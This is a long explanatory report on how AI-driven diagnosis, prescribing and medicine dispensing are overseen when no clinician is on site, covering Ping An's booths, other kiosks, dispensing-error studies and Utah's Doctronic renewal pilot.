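# Oversight of AI Diagnosis and Prescribing Where No Clinician Is on Site

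## What an on-site clinician checks, and what changes when none is present

A growing number of health services use software to take a patient's history, propose a diagnosis and prepare or issue a prescription with no doctor, nurse or other clinician in the room. Some run in booths or kiosks, others in an app on the patient's phone, and a few dispense the medicine by machine. The best documented is in Utah, where a chatbot began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Oversight of these services means people checking the software's diagnoses and prescriptions. It covers who does the checking, whether they do it before or after the patient gets the medicine, and what information they use.

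In ordinary care, several people share the checking. A prescriber (usually a doctor, in many places also a nurse practitioner or physician assistant) examines the patient, makes the diagnosis and chooses the medicine. A pharmacist checks the prescription and the packed medicine before handing it over. A licensing board decides who may prescribe and can discipline those who prescribe badly, though it rarely looks at an individual prescription unless someone complains. The Associated Press explained in a July 2026 report on Utah that US state and federal laws reserve prescribing to licensed professionals. The states oversee those professionals, while the federal Food and Drug Administration traditionally regulates medical technology.

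### One patient, from first reading to follow-up

Suppose a 41-year-old woman who feels well gets a blood pressure reading of 152/94 from a supermarket machine and buys ibuprofen there for a bad knee. The next steps are fairly well settled. Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues (2025) wrote the standard American guideline on high blood pressure for the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and other medical societies. It recommends medication for every adult whose blood pressure averages 140/90 or more.

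Her doctor starts with the history and asks early on what else she takes, to avoid treating her for years for a rise that another substance causes. Ibuprofen and related painkillers can raise blood pressure, as can decongestants, oral contraceptives, stimulants, black liquorice, alcohol and cocaine. The doctor also asks about snoring, muscle cramps and spells of sweating and palpitations, which point to secondary hypertension, meaning high pressure with a specific underlying cause. Jones and colleagues put its share at roughly 5% to 25% of adult patients. The doctor also needs to know whether she is planning a pregnancy and whether she has chest pain or sudden weakness, which with a very high reading could mean an emergency.

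During the examination that follows, a nurse repeats the blood pressure measurement with a cuff of the right size, because mistakes in posture, preparation and equipment are common and a single reading is too unreliable to act on. The doctor listens over the abdomen for the rushing sound of blood in a narrowed kidney artery, feels for enlarged kidneys, and checks for pulses in the groin, because their absence suggests a congenital narrowing of the aorta. Her face, skin and hands may show signs of a hormonal disorder. The doctor may also notice things that no protocol lists, such as a smell of alcohol in the morning, an unsteady walk, or a husband who answers every question for her.

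Such findings can overturn an obvious diagnosis. The case report *Acute Myeloid Leukemia* describes a patient with diabetes who seemed to have a straightforward infected foot wound, until swollen lymph nodes in the neck and abnormal blood tests led doctors to diagnose a blood cancer. A single case does not show how often this happens.

The doctor would still hold off on a firm diagnosis for the woman with a reading of 152/94. Jones and colleagues recommend confirming suspected hypertension outside the clinic, with home readings over several days or a cuff worn for 24 hours, because some people's pressure rises only in front of medical staff ("white-coat hypertension"). They advise prompt treatment at 160/100 and above. Doctors use blood and urine tests and an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to check for kidney damage, diabetes, thyroid disease and strain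 on the heart.

The choice of drug depends on nearly everything gathered so far. Four classes are first-line treatments, and for a pressure in her range the guideline favours two drugs of different classes, ideally in one pill. One of the four, ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril, can harm a fetus, raise potassium dangerously in people with kidney disease, and injure the kidneys when the patient also takes ibuprofen. Her answers about pregnancy and her knee may therefore determine what she is prescribed, and a prescriber who never asked could not learn of these risks from her blood pressure.

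At the pharmacy, a second professional checks for a different set of errors. The federal rule *Prospective drug review* (eCFR) requires states to provide for a review of drug therapy before each prescription reaches a patient on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to Drug Topics, a pharmacy magazine, this duty dates from a 1990 statute, and state laws now generally extend it to all patients. Florida's rule, *Prospective Drug Use Review* (Florida Administrative Code, 1993), applies to every new and refill prescription. It requires the pharmacist to look for duplicated treatment, drugs that conflict with each other or with the patient's diseases or allergies, a wrong dose or duration, over- or under-use, and abuse, and to consult the prescriber if necessary.

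This screen is limited because it relies on the medication record that the pharmacy keeps. Rhode Island EOHHS's *Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Program*, guidance from the state's health agency, requires pharmacists only to make "a reasonable effort" to maintain one. Ibuprofen bought at a supermarket will be missing from the record unless the patient mentions it. The pharmacist also does not normally repeat the examination or have the kidney results. Pharmacist verification is far better at catching a bad drug combination or the wrong tablets in the box than a wrong diagnosis.

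Counselling gives the patient one more chance to mention the ibuprofen. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), states must require pharmacists to offer Medicaid patients advice, in person whenever practicable or else by telephone, and patients may decline. The conversation is meant to prevent mistakes at home, such as doubling a dose, taking a painkiller they should avoid, or stopping the tablets because they feel no different. The last mistake is common. Jones and colleagues cite studies in which up to half of patients were not taking their blood pressure medicine as prescribed after a year.

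Follow-up can catch problems that were missed earlier. A patient who starts an ACE inhibitor or a diuretic needs a blood test within two to four weeks to check potassium, sodium and kidney function. Kidney filtration may fall by up to 30% without cause for alarm, but a larger, lasting fall can reveal a narrowed kidney artery that the doctor missed when listening with a stethoscope. The WHO suggests monthly follow-up until the patient's blood pressure reaches its target.

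### Removing the clinician from the room

Only some of these checks can be done remotely. The table shows remote clinicians separately from software that works alone.

| Check | Clinician on video | Software with no clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, medicines, pregnancy | Can ask, and can hear hesitation | Can ask everyone the same questions, but depends on the answers |
| Blood pressure | Uses a cuff at home or in a booth | Uses the same cuff, and can demand repeat readings |
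| Blood and urine tests | Can order them; the patient must visit a laboratory | Possible only if the service can order tests and receive the results |
| Face, skin, tremor, gait | Sees what the camera shows | Nothing in a text chat; something if the software analyses images |
| Heart and abdominal sounds | Needs a digital stethoscope and someone to place it | The same |
| Touch and smell | Lost | Lost |
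| Interactions, allergies, dose | Can check against the record | Can check quickly and every time, against the same incomplete record |
| Things nobody thought to ask about | Reduced | Mostly lost |

For high blood pressure, the lack of a hands-on examination matters less than one might expect, because the causes that a doctor finds by hand or with a stethoscope are mostly rare. In the guideline's list, congenital narrowing of the aorta accounts for about 0.1% of cases and narrowed kidney arteries for 0.1% to 5%. Sleep apnoea (25% to 50%), drugs and alcohol (2% to 20%) and excess of the hormone aldosterone (5% to 25%) show up mainly in the history or in blood and sleep tests. Clinicians who see patients in person overlook excess aldosterone too. In the United States, fewer than 2% of the patients who should be tested for it are tested, so a program that prompted for the test every time could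 plausibly do better.

On-site examination is an unreliable standard for comparison. *FAMULATUR PLUS*, a paper on a German course in examination skills, cites one study in which only 37% of physicians detected a narrowed mitral valve by listening to the heart, and others in which doctors left out essential checks, including blood pressure. An earlier paper on the course, *The FAMULATUR PLUS as an innovative approach for teaching physical examination skills*, attributes about three quarters of all diagnoses to history and examination together. Both papers argue for more training, which is a reason to emphasize failings. Because the three-quarters figure doesn't separate history from examination, it can't be used to estimate what a service loses when it takes only a history.

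There is decent evidence that remote care of hypertension works, provided that staff follow up on patients' readings. In the trials that Jones and colleagues reviewed, telehealth lowered blood pressure more than usual clinic care did, typically by sending home readings to staff who advised patients or adjusted their medicines. Results for mobile apps on their own were inconsistent. Readings also need to be reliable, and the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* warns against relying on smartwatches and other cuffless devices. Hypertension is an easy test of remote care because it is slow to do harm and is defined by a number. The lack of an on-site clinician would matter much more for a child with a fever or a man with pain low on the right side of his abdomen.

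### How a language model takes a history

Most of the newer services conduct the interview with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The patient types or speaks, and the model generates each question from the developer's instructions and the whole conversation so far. Many systems also use fixed checklists or look up guidelines. The model can handle rambling answers, but it produces correct and invented sentences by the same process, and both read equally well. It can write that a patient's kidneys are healthy enough for lisinopril whether or not anyone has tested them. The summary can also look complete when the patient gave a wrong answer or the model never generated a necessary question.

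### The distinctions that matter

A remote clinician takes part in the case from somewhere else, while an absent clinician takes no part before the patient gets advice or a prescription. An unstaffed clinic (a room, booth or kiosk with no clinician physically present) can have either.

Contact with a clinician can be live, by video or telephone, or asynchronous. In asynchronous contact, the patient sends a photograph or message and a provider responds later, as the Center for Connected Health Policy's *Glossary Of Telehealth Terms* (2025) explains. The US health department's page *Asynchronous direct-to-consumer telehealth* counts secure text messages as asynchronous. The two kinds are easy to confuse when a chatbot is involved, because the patient may exchange messages with the software in real time while the only doctor involved reads the transcript hours later, too late to ask questions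 during the conversation.

In AI-assisted care, software proposes a diagnosis or prescription, and a clinician decides on it before it takes effect. In autonomous prescribing, the prescription takes effect, meaning that a pharmacy may fill it, before any clinician has looked at it. A pharmacist's later verification is a real safeguard, but the prescribing is still autonomous.

An initial prescription requires a diagnosis and a choice of treatment. A renewal authorises further supplies of a medicine that a licensed prescriber has already started. Renewals are probably safer to automate, but they assume that nothing important has changed. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a changed history or situation after six months. If the woman in the example asks for more lisinopril next year, she may be pregnant, back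 on ibuprofen, or overdue for a kidney test. A fill record, the pharmacy database entry of what she collected and when, would not show any of this. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) identifies another drawback of automating renewals, since physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for checks on other health issues. A dose increase falls between the two categories but is closer to an initial prescription, because it calls for fresh judgement and a new blood test.

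Lastly, a patient needs a prescriber's authority to get the blood pressure drugs in the example, unlike the supermarket ibuprofen. Controlled medicines, such as opioids and many sedatives and stimulants, fall under additional laws because people misuse them or become dependent on them. Before prescribing a controlled medicine, the prescriber also has to judge whether the patient's story is true.

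### Three borderline cases

A patient who talks to a doctor by live video from a booth in an unstaffed clinic still has a clinician, though a remote one. If software drafts a prescription and the doctor decides whether to issue it, this is AI-assisted care. Without the draft, it is ordinary telemedicine with better equipment. If the doctor appears only on request, a prescription that the software issues without calling the doctor is autonomous, even if a doctor was available the whole time.

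An app that sends each draft to a doctor who signs it unread is harder to classify. It nominally offers AI-assisted care with prior review, meaning that a clinician approves each case before release, but in practice it prescribes autonomously because no clinician has looked at the case. A court might still treat the doctor as the prescriber because they signed. An outsider will struggle to tell the difference from the file, although approving forty cases in four minutes would suggest that the doctor didn't read them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, produces a milder version in which the doctor reads the draft but agrees too easily.

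Many US states let a pharmacist supply a limited amount of a medicine when a patient has run out and cannot reach the prescriber, usually with tighter rules for controlled medicines. These emergency refills involve neither a doctor nor AI, but the pharmacist is a clinician who reviews the case, often with the patient at the counter. That limits their value as a precedent for renewal by software. When the patient is present, the pharmacist can see that she is short of breath or visibly pregnant. The pharmacist can also refuse the refill, and answers to a licensing board for the decision.

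## Unstaffed clinics and medicine-dispensing machines

Ping An Good Doctor, a Chinese online health company, has made the most ambitious attempt so far to open unstaffed clinics in large numbers. It showed a prototype at a pharmacy trade fair in April 2018 (Tech Wire Asia, *China uses numerous AI technologies to develop an Instant Clinic*). That November it opened the first commercial version, the One-minute Clinic, in the tourist town of Wuzhen. Inside Retail Asia, a trade news site, described an "Independent Advisory Room" for the consultation and a "Smart Medicine Cabinet" with more than 100 common drugs. The clinic measured three square metres, according to Lovett's *Ping An Good Doctor showcases AI-powered, unstaffed clinics*.

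### From the door to the medicine cabinet

A visit normally starts with identification. Press accounts of Ping An's booth leave this step out, but *Developing a Capsule Clinic*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes it at the "capsule clinics" in Ningbo, a coastal city south of Shanghai. Patients there scan an identity or insurance card, which opens their medical records and lets them request a refill or a doctor. A booth without access to records has to rely on what the patient remembers about allergies and earlier prescriptions. The card doesn't prove that the person holding it is its owner, so if a daughter uses her father's card to collect his tablets, her blood pressure could be recorded in his file.

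Shanghai Daily's *Health care consultation online 24/7* described Ping An's booth as the size of a phone box, with interactive screens and basic diagnostic instruments. Patients have to use such instruments without help. If a patient puts a blood pressure cuff over a thick sleeve, the reading will be wrong unless the software detects the mistake or a doctor sees it on camera. Patients may also struggle to understand a correct result. Wang (2018), a reporter for the news agency AFP, watched a 64-year-old retired man try Ping An's automated pulse-taking machine at a Shanghai exhibition. He got his result within two minutes but didn't understand it, and said he would still need a real doctor.

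Ping An's software, the "AI Doctor", asked patients about their symptoms and medical history and then suggested a preliminary diagnosis. A doctor then joined online, and the patient could buy medicine from the cabinet next door. The software came years before today's chatbots. The company said it had trained the system on more than 300 million consultations to cover over 2,000 common diseases. The system also used a knowledge graph, a database that links symptoms, diseases and treatments.

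HTN's *Ping An Good Doctor launches a One-minute Clinic in Shanghai* (2019) describes a visit by a student named Zhao, who had a stomach ache, to a booth at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He answered detailed questions about his symptoms and drug allergies, received advice from the AI Doctor and an online doctor, and bought medicine from the cabinet. His pain soon went away. The story illustrates the process, but it is a launch-day testimonial, and most students' stomach aches go away regardless of treatment, so it is not evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

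The cabinet at the university held eye drops, antidiarrhoeal drugs, plasters and similar goods. Koh's *Ping An Good Doctor launches commercial operation of One-minute Clinics in China* reports that patients who needed something else could use the app to order it from a nearby pharmacy for delivery within an hour. It also repeats the claim that the cabinets kept their drugs "cryogenically refrigerated". Cryogenic temperatures are far below those of any household freezer, so the company presumably meant ordinary cooling.

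### What Ping An's doctors did

Ping An said that doctors took part in the consultations, but accounts of their role differ. Inside Retail Asia reported that a back office of physicians verified the AI Doctor's diagnosis and advice. Lovett wrote that the software passed its diagnosis plan to a specialist. The company spokesperson whom Koh quoted said that after the software made its suggestion, an experienced doctor joined "with supplementary recommendations". Shanghai Daily wrote that licensed doctors could give a final diagnosis and prescription "if necessary".

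These descriptions imply different safeguards. If a doctor verified every diagnosis, the booth had prior review, but if a doctor stepped in only when necessary, it relied on escalation and some patients would have left with only the software's advice. The accounts are compatible if the software could suggest plasters or an over-the-counter remedy by itself but anything on prescription needed a doctor. Ping An's phone app worked in much the same way. Its AI-assisted "receptionist", as Wang called it, collected the patient's details and transferred them to a real doctor for diagnosis. On this reading the One-minute Clinic offered AI-assisted care, and no published account shows it prescribing autonomously. National rules that took effect on 8 February 2022, which 顾, 李 and 尤 (2022) discuss in their commentary *解读《互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）》*, forbid software to take the doctor's place.

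It is less clear how carefully the doctors checked. According to Ping An Healthcare and Technology's *Announcement of Audited Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2019* (2020), the platform handled an average of 729,000 consultations a day in 2019 and had 1,409 people on its in-house medical team at the end of the year. That is about 517 consultations per person per day. Someone working eight hours a day, with no breaks or days off, would have about 56 seconds for each.

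The calculation is crude because it covers the whole platform, most of which was the phone app. A "consultation" may have been a single typed question, and one doctor can run several chats at once. The company also had contracts with 5,381 outside doctors, although it said they mainly provided non-core services such as second opinions. Even so, it seems unlikely that the in-house doctors could have examined most cases in any depth. For comparison, Inside Retail Asia cited an average of eight minutes with the doctor in an ordinary Chinese hospital visit, which took three hours including travel and waiting.

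None of these sources gives how often the doctors changed the AI Doctor's suggestion, which would settle the question. The company published a 98% satisfaction rate for its online consultations. Patients can judge whether a consultation was quick and polite, but often can't tell whether the diagnosis was right.

### How the One-minute Clinic faded

In a one-week trial at Wuzhen, Ping An's first clinic attracted nearly 100 visitors a day. The company aimed for 1,000 booths across China by the end of 2018, and its founder, Wang Tao, spoke of "hundreds of thousands" within three years, according to Yang in *Ping An Good Doctor blazes trail in developing unstaffed, AI-assisted clinics*.

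Koh reported that by January 2019 the company had placed booths in eight provinces and cities and signed contracts for nearly 1,000 units. One booth was in a Volkswagen factory. Another, at the headquarters of the video site BiliBili, had provided nearly 4,000 services and replaced an infirmary staffed by two doctors and two nurses.

The company also claimed to serve more than three million users through the booths. The figure may count everyone who lived or worked near a booth, since it can't plausibly mean visits. Even a thousand booths with 100 visitors a day each would need a month to reach three million, and the company had signed contracts for a thousand booths but may not have had them all in operation.

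The scheme is hard to trace after the university booth opened in spring 2019. Ping An Healthcare and Technology issued its *Annual Report 2018* at the height of the publicity, but the chairman's statement and business review in it do not mention the clinics. In his statement a year later, the chairman instead promoted a service that let customers at ordinary pharmacies scan a code with their phones and consult a doctor online. The number of pharmacies working with the company rose from 15,000 at the end of 2018 to 94,000 at the end of 2019. In 2026 a company release carried by AAP, the Australian news agency, described a service that reached patients through partner hospitals, one-hour delivery and 240,000 chain pharmacies.

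The most likely explanation is that the booths became unnecessary. A press release reproduced in wallstreet-online's *Ping An Unveils AI Technology at International Maritime Silk Road Forum* had called the clinic "an offline extension of the app". A printed code on a pharmacy counter extends the app just as well, costs almost nothing, and lets the pharmacy's existing staff hand over medicine from its own stock. Some booths may have stayed open for years, but the company never reported a number close to its target of hundreds of thousands.

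A later review, *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare*, still describes a national roll-out of the One-minute Clinic as "planned". It also says the booth diagnoses "more than 100 common diseases", whereas the company had claimed 2,000 diseases and about 100 drugs.

### Booths in other places

Most other services with names like "AI clinic" or "smart clinic" give software a smaller role than the names suggest. In several, a doctor sees the patient by video, and the technology is mainly a camera, some sensors and a medicine cabinet.

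| Service | What the software does | What people do | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute Clinic, China | Takes a history and suggests a diagnosis | A doctor joins online | Cabinet with about 100 drugs |
| Capsule clinic, Ningbo | Opens records, books doctors, helps plan the stock | A doctor consults by video and prescribes | Automated pharmacy |
| AkosMD, India | Drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan | A remote doctor confirms; staff on site assist | Through a supply network |
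| OnMed CareStation, United States | Transmits video and sensor readings | A clinician runs the whole consultation by video | Usually a prescription to a pharmacy |
| Fullerton DigiHealth Kiosk, Singapore | Supports the video visit and the vending | A doctor consults remotely | Automated vending |
| Synyi AI clinic, Saudi Arabia | Interviews the patient and proposes treatment | A doctor reviews and signs the plan | By prescription |

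The capsule clinics are the best described of the services that rely on a video doctor. Each is a room of about 20 square metres, and the Yinzhou district of Ningbo has been testing them since 2020. A doctor from a larger hospital appears on screen, prescribes if necessary, and can refer the patient to the parent hospital for tests or admission. Each clinic is the responsibility of a community health centre no more than 15 minutes away. Li and colleagues write that AI can help doctors detect lesions and work faster, but the doctor makes the diagnosis in the procedure they describe.

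By October 2022, 15 capsule clinics had served 12,219 users. That is about 815 per clinic, or just over two new users a day if the average clinic had been open for a year. The district nevertheless planned more than 190. Prescription medicine was bought by 94% of users, while fewer than 5% bought only over-the-counter products. Because the clinics mainly provide prescription drugs, and do so at any hour, the quality of the video consultation matters more than it would if they sold mostly over-the-counter products.

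The paper gives no rate of misdiagnosis or dispensing errors. Its evidence on patients' experience comes from six interviews. Five interviewees praised the convenience, while a 68-year-old retired woman said she had never been inside a clinic because she was too old for smart devices. The corresponding author works at the health bureau of the district that runs the clinics, so the paper's favorable account calls for some caution.

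AkosMD, a start-up in India, uses software for more of the work. At its clinic near Delhi, patients use diagnostic tools on themselves, and the software turns their symptoms and vital signs into a diagnosis and treatment plan for a remote doctor to confirm, according to Ang in *AkosMD opens AI-powered clinic in India*. As described, this is AI-assisted care with prior review. The clinic also has staff on site to assist the remote doctor. Even staff without medical training can straighten a cuff or call for help when a patient faints, so results from this clinic would not be good evidence about an unstaffed booth. Ang relied on a company release, which gave no results for either setting.

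The same article mentions kiosks that Fullerton Health, a Singapore healthcare company, set up for migrant workers during the Covid-19 pandemic, which combined telemedicine with automated vending of medicines. OnMed's CareStation in the United States is a booth where the patient talks to a live clinician by video on a large screen while the clinician reads measurements such as temperature and blood pressure. Both use ordinary telemedicine consultations, so the questions about autonomous prescribing don't arise.

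In 2025 Synyi AI, a Shanghai company, opened a trial clinic with a Saudi hospital group in Al-Ahsa, in eastern Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg reported that patients described their symptoms to software called "Dr. Hua" on a tablet, while human assistants took measurements and images. The software then proposed a treatment plan for a human doctor to review and sign. It initially covered about 30 respiratory illnesses, including asthma and sore throats. Doctors were also on hand for emergencies, so the site was not an unstaffed clinic in the sense used here, although headlines called it the first AI doctor clinic. The company claimed an error rate below 0.3% in earlier testing, but a developer's own test result is weak evidence of how the software would handle patients with conditions it doesn't cover.

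The most expensive failure was Forward, a primary-care company in San Francisco. In November 2023 it announced $100 million in new funding and its CarePods, self-service booths for malls, gyms and offices. Members paying about $99 a month could scan their bodies, take their own blood samples and receive results on a screen, while the company's clinicians worked in the background. Forward closed a year later. Business Insider reported that it had planned thousands of CarePods and opened only a handful, that the automated blood draws often failed, and that some people got stuck inside during testing.

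Those hardware and business failures show how much of an ordinary visit depends on someone who can find a vein or open a door. They aren't evidence that Forward's software gave bad advice. Ping An avoided the hardest hardware problems by leaving out blood tests, but it also lost the information those tests provide. The woman with a reading of 152/94, for example, would leave such a booth without a kidney test.

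### How a dispensing machine works

A medicine-dispensing machine doesn't need AI, or even a remote doctor. The clearest example is Amazon's kiosks, which the company began installing in December 2025 in Los Angeles offices of One Medical, its chain of primary-care clinics. The prescriber sees the patient in person, and the patient then collects the medicine from a machine in the same building, without a pharmacist on site.

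Each Amazon kiosk holds hundreds of common medicines, including antibiotics, inhalers and blood pressure drugs, and Amazon adjusts the selection to what the doctors at that office usually prescribe. TechTarget's *Amazon Pharmacy debuts drug-dispensing kiosks at One Medical* reported that the kiosks exclude controlled medicines and drugs that need refrigeration, such as insulin. Excluding controlled medicines keeps the most attractive targets for theft and misuse out of an unattended machine, and excluding refrigerated drugs prevents a power cut from spoiling the contents.

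A fixed stock can also influence what a doctor prescribes. One Medical's doctors can see whether a drug is in the kiosk when they write the prescription, according to *В США начали работать первые аптечные киоски компании Amazon*, a report from the Russian pharmacy site Pharmapractice. The National Community Pharmacists Association, which represents independent American pharmacies, objected that doctors might choose from the limited stock instead of fitting the drug to the patient. Its members compete with Amazon, but the concern is reasonable. If the blood pressure guideline favours a two-drug pill and the kiosk holds only single drugs, the convenient choice is not the better one. Amazon answers that patients can order anything else from its online pharmacy. The pressure to prescribe from stock would be stronger in a booth like Ping An's, where the cabinet holds 100 products and the company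 profits from selling them.

The prescription then goes to Amazon Pharmacy, where a pharmacist verifies it. The patient completes and pays for the order in the app, which calculates the insured price and issues a code to scan at the kiosk. After the patient scans the code, a remote pharmacist carries out a final review, and the kiosk releases the medicine only if the pharmacist approves. In Ningbo, the medicine cabinet operates under the approval of the physical clinic responsible for it. The published descriptions of Ping An's cabinet don't say who, if anyone, approved each release.

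A code on a phone identifies only the order, so anyone holding the phone can collect the medicine. This is convenient for carers, and ordinary pharmacies often hand medicines to relatives too, but staff there can at least ask who is collecting them.

A scanner in these machines usually reads the barcode on each pack when a worker loads it and again before the machine releases it. Some machines also photograph the pack or label so that a pharmacist elsewhere can compare the picture with the prescription. Scanning doesn't check the contents, so if someone put the wrong tablets into a bottle before labelling it, the barcode will still match and the patient will get the wrong drug. This risk is lower with packs sealed by the manufacturer than with bottles filled by a pharmacy.

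A machine can handle expired and recalled stock better than people can. A simple retail barcode identifies only the product, but the two-dimensional codes that American law requires on most prescription packs also contain the batch number and expiry date. If the machine records these during loading, it can withhold expired packs, and the operator can block a recalled batch in every kiosk at once. A worker still has to remove the packs. Patients who have already collected packs from a recalled batch also need a warning, which the operator can send only if it recorded which batch each patient received. If a pharmacy repackages the tablets, it has to copy the batch number onto its own label, or this protection is lost.

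### Advice through a screen

Remote counselling is possible at a kiosk but easier to skip, because the patient, rather than the pharmacist, has to start the conversation. Amazon told critics that its kiosks can connect patients to a pharmacist by video when needed. Douglas Hoey, who heads the independent pharmacists' association, argued that the model reduces pharmacy care to an ordinary purchase and ignores the value of talking to a trained specialist. Amazon and the association both have a commercial interest in the dispute.

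A pharmacist at a counter can prompt the woman with high blood pressure to mention her ibuprofen, but at a kiosk she has no reason to press the video button unless she knows she has a question. The operator could require a short conversation for every new medicine, or at least make the patient answer a question about painkillers before the machine opens. Either step would slow down a service that people use for its speed.

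Amazon defends the kiosks by saying that patients never fill nearly a third of prescriptions, partly because it takes an extra trip. The problem is serious, but the national figure doesn't show how many of those prescriptions patients would fill at a kiosk. Some patients don't fill a prescription because of the price or because they don't want the drug. A fair test would compare the share of prescriptions filled by patients from offices with and without a kiosk, and then check whether they kept taking the medicine.

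Scotland has tried a version that gives the pharmacist a much larger role. *Tele-pharmacy in rural Scotland* (Inch, Notman and colleagues, 2017) evaluated a dispensing robot in a rural community with a video link to a pharmacist elsewhere. The robot stored and delivered the medicines but had no part in diagnosis, and the pharmacist supplied the professional judgement. The Scottish machine and Amazon's kiosk both rely on remote pharmacist verification, and neither is an unstaffed clinic.

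### Dispensing errors with and without a pharmacist on site

Staffed pharmacies make mistakes too. In *National Observational Study of Prescription Dispensing Accuracy and Safety in 50 Pharmacies*, Flynn, Barker and Carnahan (2003) compared filled prescriptions in American pharmacies with the prescribers' orders. They found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, a rate of 1.7%, and judged five of the errors clinically important. At that rate, a pharmacy that fills 250 prescriptions a day would make about four errors a day, most of them minor.

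The closest comparison between remote and on-site pharmacists comes from North Dakota, where small towns had lost their pharmacies. The state allowed technicians to prepare medicines at remote sites while a pharmacist supervised by video. *Do remote community telepharmacies have higher medication error rates than traditional community pharmacies?* (Friesner, Scott and colleagues, 2011) compared 14 such sites with eight ordinary pharmacies between 2005 and 2008. The remote sites reported 631 errors in 47,078 prescriptions (1.3%), and the ordinary pharmacies reported 1,002 in 123,346 (0.8%).

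The remote sites reported about five more errors per thousand prescriptions. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, given the size of the counts, but staff reported the errors themselves, and a few conscientious record-keepers could account for much of it. A site being studied as an experiment may well record more of its mistakes than an established pharmacy does. Self-reporting also means that the remote sites' 1.3% error rate, though lower than the 1.7% in Flynn's study, doesn't show that they were safer than the average American pharmacy. Flynn's team looked for errors, while the North Dakota figures include only those that staff noticed and admitted.

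The study suggests that supervision by video needn't lead to a large rise in dispensing errors. It is weaker evidence about kiosks, because the North Dakota sites had a trained technician in the room who could notice an odd-looking tablet, answer simple questions and connect the patient to the pharmacist. A kiosk has no technician, but it also eliminates some of the manual picking in which mistakes happen, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

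Evidence on the scanners themselves is stronger, though it comes from a hospital. *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events before and after Implementing Bar Code Technology in the Pharmacy* (Poon, Cina and colleagues, 2006) covered 115,164 doses at a large Boston hospital pharmacy before it introduced barcode scanning and 253,984 afterward. Where staff had to scan every dose, the errors that scanning was meant to prevent fell by 93% to 96%. Where they did not have to, those errors fell by only 60%, and potentially harmful ones became more common.

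This is probably the most useful finding for anyone buying a dispensing machine. A machine that scans each pack as it is dispensed applies the safer method every time, whereas staff may tire or scan only one of ten identical boxes. If the machine scans packs only during loading and then identifies them by shelf position, it repeats the weaker method, because a misplaced box can reach a patient without another check.

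### Right box, wrong diagnosis

All of these studies counted differences between the prescription and the medicine the patient received, so a correctly filled prescription for the wrong disease would count as a success.

| Error | Can the dispensing machine prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong drug or strength taken from the shelf | Yes, if it scans every pack before release |
| Expired or recalled pack | Yes, if it records batch and expiry date |
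| Wrong tablets inside a correctly labelled bottle | No |
| Another person collects the medicine | Only if it checks identity as well as the code |
| Dangerous combination with a recorded medicine | Only with a separate prescription check |
| Dangerous combination with a medicine missing from the record | No, unless someone asks the patient |
| Wrong diagnosis, or a drug the patient doesn't need | No |

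Software can check the prescription before the machine prepares the order. *Artificial intelligence-based internet hospital pharmacy services in China* (Bu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes an online pharmacy that did this at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's system screened prescriptions automatically using programmed rules, and patients received a code for collecting their medicines. Such rules can catch an excessive dose or a drug that conflicts with a recorded allergy. Some systems also check whether a drug suits the recorded diagnosis, but this assumes the diagnosis is right.

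If a woman with high blood pressure is pregnant and nobody has asked, a prescription for lisinopril, which can harm a fetus, can pass every later check. The dose is normal, the drug fits the diagnosis, and her record shows no conflict. The scanner confirms the drug and expiry date, and the machine releases the pack under her name. A pharmacist on a video link could catch the mistake by asking whether she might be pregnant, but one who sees only the order and a photograph of the pack could not.

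## Physician review before release, afterwards and by sample

The checks at a dispensing machine compare the medicine with the prescription, but catching a bad prescription requires a clinician to read the patient's case. In Utah's pilots, a physician usually does this from the software's record of the conversation. At the start of each pilot, physicians read every case before the prescription goes out. If the results satisfy the state, they read the cases afterwards, and eventually only a sample.

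### What a physician can still prevent

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure uses an app to renew her lisinopril, and the app doesn't check whether she is pregnant. Under prior review, a physician who notices the gap can ask her before she gets the tablets. She has to wait for the review, which matters if she has already run out.

Under retrospective review, a physician checks every case after the software has sent the prescription. If a patient collects 90 one-a-day tablets on Monday and a physician reads her case on Friday, she has taken about five of them. The physician can phone her to stop the medicine, which spares her most of the supply, or cancel the prescription if she hasn't collected it yet. This delay is tolerable for a medicine that causes harm slowly, but retrospective review protects much less against a severe allergic reaction, which may happen before the physician reads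 the case.

Under sample review, a physician checks only a fraction of cases after the fact. If the fraction is 10%, there is a 90% chance that no physician reads a given patient's case. Reviewers may still notice from the sample that the app keeps failing to ask about pregnancy, and the company can then fix the fault for later patients. Sample review is quality control on the software, but it does little for a patient who has already received the wrong drug.

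A pilot counts as AI-assisted care only if a physician reviews each prescription before its release. If physicians review prescriptions afterwards or by sample, the AI is prescribing autonomously, and the pharmacist is the last clinician who can stop the medicine.

### Doctronic and the disputed number 250

Doctronic runs a free chatbot for health questions and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Utah announced its pilot with the company on 6 January 2026 in the Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. In the pilot, the software handles prescription renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, puts the price of a renewal at $4. The price difference helps explain why the company would like doctors to stop reading every case.

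The pilot operates under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which the state agrees not to enforce named licensing rules against one company. The text is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although titled a draft, it is signed, and the last signature is dated 24 October 2025. The 12-month term began that day, more than two months before the announcement, and the company may request one extension of up to a year.

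Schedule A of the contract permits the software to authorise renewals. It also exempts doctors from state enforcement if they serve as the named prescriber without dealing directly with the patient. A doctor's name on a renewal therefore does not prove that the doctor read the case.

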